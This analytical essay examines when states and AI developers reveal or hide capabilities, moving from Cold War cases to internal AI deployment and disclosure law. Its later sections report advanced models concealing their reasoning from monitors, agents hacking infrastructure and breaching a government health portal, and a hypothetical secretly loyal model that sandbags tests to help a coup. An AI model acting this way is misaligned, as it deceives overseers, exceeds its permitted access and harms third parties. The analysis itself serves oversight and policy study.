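The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) argued in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states have more reason to reveal "clandestine capabilities" than is commonly thought. These capabilities usually depend on a weakness that the opponent could repair. An enemy who learns that a cyber attack can disable his missiles may fix the software and make the attack worthless, whereas he would still have to fight a new tank after learning about it. Revealing a clandestine capability therefore invites countermeasures, but it can also deter an attack or discourage an opponent from competing.

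Their theory predicts that a state will reveal a capability more readily when it has other ways to do the same job and doubts that the opponent can respond effectively. Suppose a capability is worth 10 a year to its owner for ten years, and revealing it prompts the opponent to start work on a countermeasure. The owner's loss depends on whether it has a substitute and whether the countermeasure works.

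| | Opponent needs 1 year to respond | Opponent needs 8 years to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | 90 | 20 |
| Owner has a substitute that is 80 per cent as good | 18 | 4 |

A political gain worth 30 would justify revealing the capability in every case except the first.

Green and Long described real examples close to the two extremes in an earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017). According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, which could interfere with Soviet military command. If so, the Americans had good reason to keep it secret, because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it could intercept Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This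 ability was useful but hardly unique, and to counter it the Soviets would have had to change procedures and encryption across a large organisation that was resistant to change.

The best time to reveal a capability also depends on how long the gain will last. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said that a state fighting a major war will use what it has. In a crisis, the opponent may back down when a capability is revealed, but can then repair the weakness and return to the dispute in two years. Long thought that revealing works best in a long peacetime competition, where it can change what the opponent builds.

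### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long tested their theory on American efforts to track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States a warning of major war that it could not easily get in other ways. Officials kept the tracking secret because they feared the Soviets could escape it by making their submarines quieter. The Soviets learned of it from a spy ring led by John Walker in the US Navy. They built missiles with a much longer range, which let the submarines stay close to home under the protection of other Soviet forces. The United States needed years to recover even part of its advantage.

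American intelligence also took a long time to understand the Soviet response. Dismukes, in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, writes that it did not properly recognize the protected areas until the early 1980s, and estimates that the delay set US naval planners back about a decade.

By then the United States had regained some of its ability to find the submarines, and naval leaders discussed this much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines, however much they learned. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial power, and convince them it was too high to climb.

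The Soviet response to Walker's betrayal is the best evidence in this case, because it confirmed the fears that had led officials to keep the secret. The openness of the 1980s is harder to interpret. Admirals who describe their successes to Congress are usually also asking for money, and Mahnken notes that the people who run weapons programmes often want publicity for that reason. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of submarine warfare, also calls 1960 to 1980 "the Happy Time" and 1980 to 1990 a period of "Acoustic Parity" in its chapter titles. If Soviet submarines were becoming nearly as quiet as American ones, the officials' confidence was partly mistaken or partly a bluff.

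AI could reopen this contest. OpenAI has considered a world in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. A state that could find submarines its opponents thought were hidden would again have to choose between revealing that ability to deter them and keeping it secret to continue tracking the submarines.

### When rivals copy instead of repairing

David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to others, in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. An opponent who hears about a capability may copy it as well as defend against it. Suppose the opponent in the earlier example needs eight years to find a countermeasure but only three to build a copy, which then does damage worth 10 a year. If the owner has no substitute, the loss from revealing rises from 20 to 90. Even with a substitute, the loss is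 74, because the substitute doesn't protect against the copy. The risk is smaller if the opponent would soon have built the capability anyway.

For AI developers, copying matters more than repair. A model that proves theorems or prices tunnels keeps working after others hear about it, as the tank did, and competitors respond mainly by building their own models.

A model's discoveries may still be clandestine in Green and Long's sense. A software flaw or a share-price forecast can lose its value once the wrong person learns of it. A developer can therefore advertise the model while hiding its discoveries, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

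### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used a formal model of two rival states to examine crises. They found that revealing a secret weapon can make sense in three situations:

- A much stronger state, whose opponent has underestimated it, can reveal a weapon instead of applying direct military pressure.
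- A state facing an equally strong but reckless opponent can use the weapon to make him reconsider the risks.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can use it to restore its reputation. The study expects Russia to do this because of its poor performance in Ukraine.

The opponent has to notice the weapon, believe in it and draw the intended conclusion. Jensen and colleagues illustrate their argument mainly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, where they can assume that the message gets through, but real governments may be less attentive.

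Long was more doubtful than Jensen and colleagues about revealing capabilities in a crisis, but both expect it to provide more time. Jensen and colleagues hope the two sides will use that time to negotiate, while Long expects the opponent to use it for repairs.

Companies are better placed here because they can often lock in what they gain. Suppose a larger company, unaware of the model, offers to buy the tunnel firm for $300 million. The firm can demonstrate the model and ask for $500 million. If the buyer signs, the sellers keep the extra $200 million even if every competitor has a similar model two years later. But if the buyer declines, it still knows about the model.

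### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state can reveal part of an advantage and hide the rest. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, points out that a state can convince others that its missiles will hit ships at a great distance without revealing the technical details.

The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced the technology, partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel a new bomber. But the Pentagon did not unveil the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, until November 1988, five years after it entered service. According to Green and Long, the United States also appears to have fed the Soviets false information about how stealth worked. In 1988 the CIA reported that the Soviets understood stealth well enough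 to anticipate the threat, but the agency had no evidence that they had a system to counter it.

Mahnken reports that the Soviets increased spending on air defence by 8 per cent a year after the F-117's deployment. This suited the Americans, who preferred the Soviets to spend their money on defence. An AI developer usually has less to gain from making its competitors spend more, because the money may pay for a better model.

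Using the F-117 in combat exposed more about it than the announcements had. Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia. In 1986 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had kept the aircraft out of an attack on Libya because he did not want to reveal that it existed.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. It added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the price of the B-2, a later stealth bomber. In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun so secretly that its army had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

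### What a published result gives away

A mathematical proof is a convenient way for a developer to show what an unreleased model can do. Experts can check it without using the model, and it doesn't reveal the model's weights. OpenAI advertised Astra this way before releasing it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 is a much more famous result, and even investors who can't follow the argument will recognise its importance.

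Competitors learn from such a result that the goal is achievable, who achieved it and roughly when. They may also learn something from the proof, such as which mathematical techniques the model combined, but little about how the developer trained the model. Regulators learn that the company may have a stronger system than the ones it sells, which gives them a reason to ask for access. They may also suspect abilities that the company did not mean to reveal, since a model that is good at mathematics may also be good at breaking ciphers.

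Readers cannot tell from a proof how often the model fails, how much computing power it used or how much people helped. If a developer publishes ten solutions, the model may have tried 12 problems or 1,000. The theorems are true either way, but a model that solves most of the problems it tries is a far greater advantage than one that solves 1 per cent at enormous expense.

### How can observers recognise a bluff?

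Governments have often exaggerated their strength. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its few Bison bombers so that the fleet looked much larger. In the 1980s, American missile defence researchers testing an interceptor planned to blow up the target missile if the interceptor came close, so that a miss would look like a hit. In the first three tests, the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work. Before the fourth, in June 1984, the researchers removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and officials reported a hit.

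The fourth test therefore showed less than it seemed to, even if the interceptor did hit the target, because Soviet observers could not see how much help it had received. Mahnken cites a New York Times headline that said the deception had fooled Congress as well as the Kremlin. A company that misled its investors this way could face a fraud case.

Observers can protect themselves from selective evidence by choosing the test. Suppose an ordinary estimator comes within 1 per cent of a tunnel's final cost one time in ten. If the tunnel firm shows its bank ten estimates this accurate, it has proved almost nothing, because any firm with 100 old estimates would have about ten like that. But if the bank picks ten tunnels whose costs the firm can't know, and the results are independent, an ordinary estimator would come that close on all ten only once in 10 billion attempts. The bank would find out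 how good the firm's model is without learning how it works.

If the tunnels are still under construction, the firm can publish a hash of its estimates now, as Anthropic did with software flaws, and reveal the estimates when the costs are known. With forecasts, however, the firm could publish hashes of 1,000 different sets of estimates and later reveal only the best one, so the bank needs to know that there was only one set.

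Observers who can't judge a capability themselves can rely on an independent tester, as the public did when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos. Appearances are a poor substitute for testing. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships kept better missiles hidden in the hull.

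### Which aims need an audience?

| Aim | Visibility or concealment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring an attack | Visibility | The attacker has to believe in the capability before deciding |
| Attracting investors or staff | Visibility, at least in private | They want evidence before they commit themselves |
| Strengthening a bargaining position | Visibility | The other side concedes only if it believes in the advantage |
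| Persuading others to repair a weakness | Visibility of the danger | They need a reason to pay; the method can stay secret |
| Exploiting a software flaw or a broken cipher | Concealment | The target can repair the flaw or replace the cipher |
| Trading on a better forecast | Concealment | Others would move the price first |
| Running a covert influence operation | Concealment of who is behind it | The audience would discount the message |
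| Winning contracts with lower costs | Either | The customer cares about the price |
| Speeding up research | Either | The results are useful whether or not others know how the owner got them |

An owner with several of these aims should usually begin with the ones that need concealment, because disclosure can't be undone. The tunnel firm could bid for three years without revealing its model and then show the bank its record. But while it waits, a competitor may announce a similar model, and the bank will then be much less impressed by the firm's.

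## How much can a developer gain by using a model only inside the company?

Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. If the tunnel firm uses its model to decide which ground surveys to buy, or to help train a better version of the model, no customer or competitor receives the model's output. The firm owns the computers, so no model provider keeps its prompts, and no broker or social platform is involved. The benefits reach the outside world later, as a better product or decision, and by then they could have many causes. Planning and advice leave even fewer traces than research, which produces code and experiments that colleagues can look at.

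The internal version of a model can also be more useful than the public one. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Developers may also let internal systems read private code, change experiments and start training runs. A customer who tests the public product therefore learns little about what the same model can do for its developer.

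### What developers report about their own research

OpenAI published two sets of figures in late 2026. In September, it said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November, and The Rundown AI summarises the main results in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent here is a model that uses a computer to work through a task by itself.

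| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

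An agent that fails at more than half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose she gives it a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the work herself if the agent has failed. At a 23 per cent success rate, she saves an average of 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 11 minutes, per task. At 46 per cent, she saves about 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate saves her almost five times as much time because checking still takes half an hour.

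Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

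OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without, each works about 1.7 times as fast. But people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment that the evaluation group METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

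Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, weighted by the time the work would take people. This share was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Some of the ratings used to calculate the 26 per cent figure came from Claude.

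After examining Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But the 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-defined tasks.

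The two Anthropic figures are compatible only if Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. If it did the 26 per cent it leads instantly and didn't affect the rest, the same research would take 74 per cent as long, making the pace only 1.35 times the old one. To reach 1.9 times, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.4 times as fast as before. That is plausible for researchers who use Claude all day, but no controlled experiment has tested it.

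Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the companies' data. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at work with the length predicted from benchmarks. The predicted length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the gains are small, because an agent that handles only short tasks can still save hours if it handles enough of them.

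Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence that a research method works often reveals something about the method, so a developer can't easily prove how much it has gained without helping its competitors make some of the same gains.

### How a lead could grow out of sight

Using a model to speed up research matters more than most other internal uses because it can produce a better model, which speeds up the next round of research. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its closest follower and both work at the same pace. If the leader speeds up to 1.9 times that pace and the follower doesn't, then a year later the lead is 7 + 0.9 × 12, or about 18 months of progress at the original pace. If the follower's own agents speed it up to 1.5 times the original pace, the lead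 grows to only about 12 months.

Customers would see the speedup late. A developer that sells each model six months after finishing it always has six months of progress that the public hasn't seen. At 1.9 times the old pace, those six months would produce progress that used to take more than 11. Outsiders who assumed the old pace would underestimate the unseen progress by almost half.

This calculation assumes that the speed-up lasts. Good ideas may become harder to find, and work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of the time. OpenAI expects such work and computing power to become important bottlenecks, and cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year.

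The follower can also catch up by hiring the leader's staff or training on the answers of the leader's model. Never selling access to the model largely prevents that training, so keeping the model internal protects the lead as well as hiding it.

### Could exclusive access help a few people seize power?

The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that a developer could gain a lot from using a model only internally. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. Davidson and his colleagues argue that if everyone had such systems, different groups could keep one another in check. The danger arises when only one group has them, and they expect access to narrow in two ways.

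Access to the most capable AI could become concentrated in one company or project, and among a few people inside it. Training runs are becoming more expensive, the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the leading projects. As models become more dangerous, the leading company has good reasons to restrict who can use them, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, the company no longer needs to give hundreds of researchers access to its best model. Its leaders might also hide how capable their AI is, for example by having a model that is secretly loyal to them perform badly in tests.

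The paper describes several ways the group could then take power. The group could hack military robots and drones, design weapons without human engineers who might report them, or use superhuman political advice to assist an ordinary coup.

The report discusses systems that did not exist when Forethought published it in April 2025, and only some steps of its argument have evidence behind them. Developers do use models internally for months before release. The same three American companies still have the best public models, which fits the report's argument, but several Chinese companies follow within months, so the field has not yet narrowed to one company. No public evidence suggests that an executive has reserved a model for a private group. OpenAI's figures so far show the opposite, with agents in daily use across its research staff.

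A coup also requires physical action outside the company at some point, which others may notice. A secret army needs factories, and hacked drones have to be flown. The chance of being noticed protects the public less against a coup than against a trader or propagandist, because they have to keep operating after each exposure, while a coup needs to stay secret only until it succeeds. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the preparations can remain entirely digital, which is easier in a country whose army has already automated many of its weapons.

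Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised a related concern that companies could gather power unnoticed, even if no one plans a coup. It also considered a model with its own aims that helps build its successors and passes those aims on. Apollo warned that outside researchers understand internal systems less well than any others, and that laws written for products might not cover them. It acknowledged that outsiders knew little about existing internal deployment. The company figures from 2026 supply some of the missing information, but they mostly cover how much staff use the models and include very little about other uses.

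### What a developer loses by not selling

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to R&D World. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that much of that money pays for computing power. A developer that lost customers by withholding its best model could end up with fewer chips for the research it was trying to speed up.

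A cheaper plan is to sell the second-best model and keep the best for internal use. The developer loses only the extra amount customers would have paid for the best model, provided that no competitor sells anything as good as the second-best. If the closest competitor is seven months behind and releases everything at once, the developer can hold each model back for about seven months before its products lose their lead. If that competitor were only two months behind, holding models back for seven months would soon drive customers away.

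Customers also find faults that staff miss. Suppose a model makes some serious mistake once in 100 million requests. A company whose 5,000 employees each make 100 requests a day would see it about once in 200 days, while a public service that handles a billion requests a day would see it about ten times a day. Publishing results can also expose faults. OpenAI released mathematical work from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

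By November some employees wanted their companies to give up this revenue and feedback for safety reasons. Mills's sources said that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed they could safely release the strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Under one proposal, the companies would keep such models internal and use them to build products for the public in fields such as science and mathematics.

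Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but leaves the developer as its only user and doesn't limit what the model might do by itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Both companies' leaders have also proposed slowing the research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend in September that the company published its first figures. In November he suggested "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He proposed basing the limits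 partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which developers rarely publish. A limit based on loss would apply even to models that are never sold, so it is more relevant to internal use than any rule about releases. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its internal models much more capable.

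### Incidents that exposed internal models

Mills's article is itself an example of insiders exposing a private AI advantage. Her sources described how strong the unreleased models were and how some of them behaved. They said that in internal tests, the most advanced models had concealed their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a false account of it. If that is right, a developer may not fully know what its own unreleased models are doing.

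Models have also been exposed by their actions outside the company. Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to unreleased models. OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI and METR published findings on the incident. An internal model that breaks into someone else's computers leaves evidence there, and the developer can't control who sees it.

OpenAI revealed a good deal about its research when it described how it responded to agents compromising its research infrastructure. On 20 July 2026, after discovering the compromise, the company shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, it further restricted Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for Astra-class models fell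 by 59 per cent in the following week.

Researchers put most of the freed chips to other uses. Work on other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing that went into training, and that restricting one internal model reduced the total by only about 2 per cent.

Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had in June breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A target that doesn't notice a breach depends on the developer to report it, and the developer may take months to discover what its agent did or to decide whom to tell.

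In these incidents, agents acted improperly on other people's systems. They provide no evidence of how often developers use unreleased models for lawful research, planning or advice, which outsiders would have no reason to investigate.

### Which disclosure duties reach internal use?

When Forethought wrote about this in April 2025, no law required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Listed companies also have duties to their investors.

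| Rules | Information about internal use | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk; critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus registration of the company | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years |
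| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company's general safety framework; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Framework within five business days of confirmation; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| US securities law | Facts that matter to investors, in regular reports; material cyber incidents | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission | Every quarter and year; certain events within four business days |

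Both states shorten the deadline for incidents to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California and New York also require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively". A model that writes most of a company's code surely qualifies, but one that advises three executives might not, even though its use could matter more.

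The quarterly summaries are confidential, so competitors and the public don't see them. The state doesn't see the test results behind the summaries and has no independent way to check them. Summaries also go out of date quickly. In the three months between summaries, a developer working at 1.9 times its old pace makes progress that would previously have taken nearly six months. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report sooner.

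Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

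SB 53 may not cover some internal models. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. If his figures include all the operations that count toward the law's threshold, a developer could build one of the world's strongest models without having to give California a summary of how it uses that model internally. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of California's threshold, 10²⁵ operations.

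SB 53's incident rules are also narrower than they sound. An event generally counts as critical only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophic risk materialises. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Medicare, might not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to an office in California, not to the Australian government.

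New York's registration rule will let the state identify which companies to ask, which California's rules don't, but it won't show which systems those companies run. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would go further and let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would apply only when the model leaves the company.

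European law applies less directly to internal use. Kwon and Casper argue that it covers most internal models, because a company that connects its model to tools and uses the resulting system has put it "into service". Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice must report in detail on a model's abilities when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the company's general framework and, if something went badly wrong, an incident report.

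Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. The ban on retaliation doesn't cover the company's other researchers, or anyone who goes to the press, as Mills's sources did. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

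Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now also has to report to investors. What it must disclose under securities law depends on what matters to the share price, which overlaps only partly with what matters to safety. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that omissions make misleading. A listed developer can therefore often say nothing about an internal model, but it can't mislead investors about its research. The four-day reporting rule for cyber incidents covers threats to the company's own systems and data, not harm that its agents do to someone else's.

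Developers have started to volunteer more than these rules require. OpenAI said in September that the law should require it and other companies to track publicly how far AI is automating their research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk staff's. METR's agreement with Anthropic contained a useful provision for such arrangements. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.
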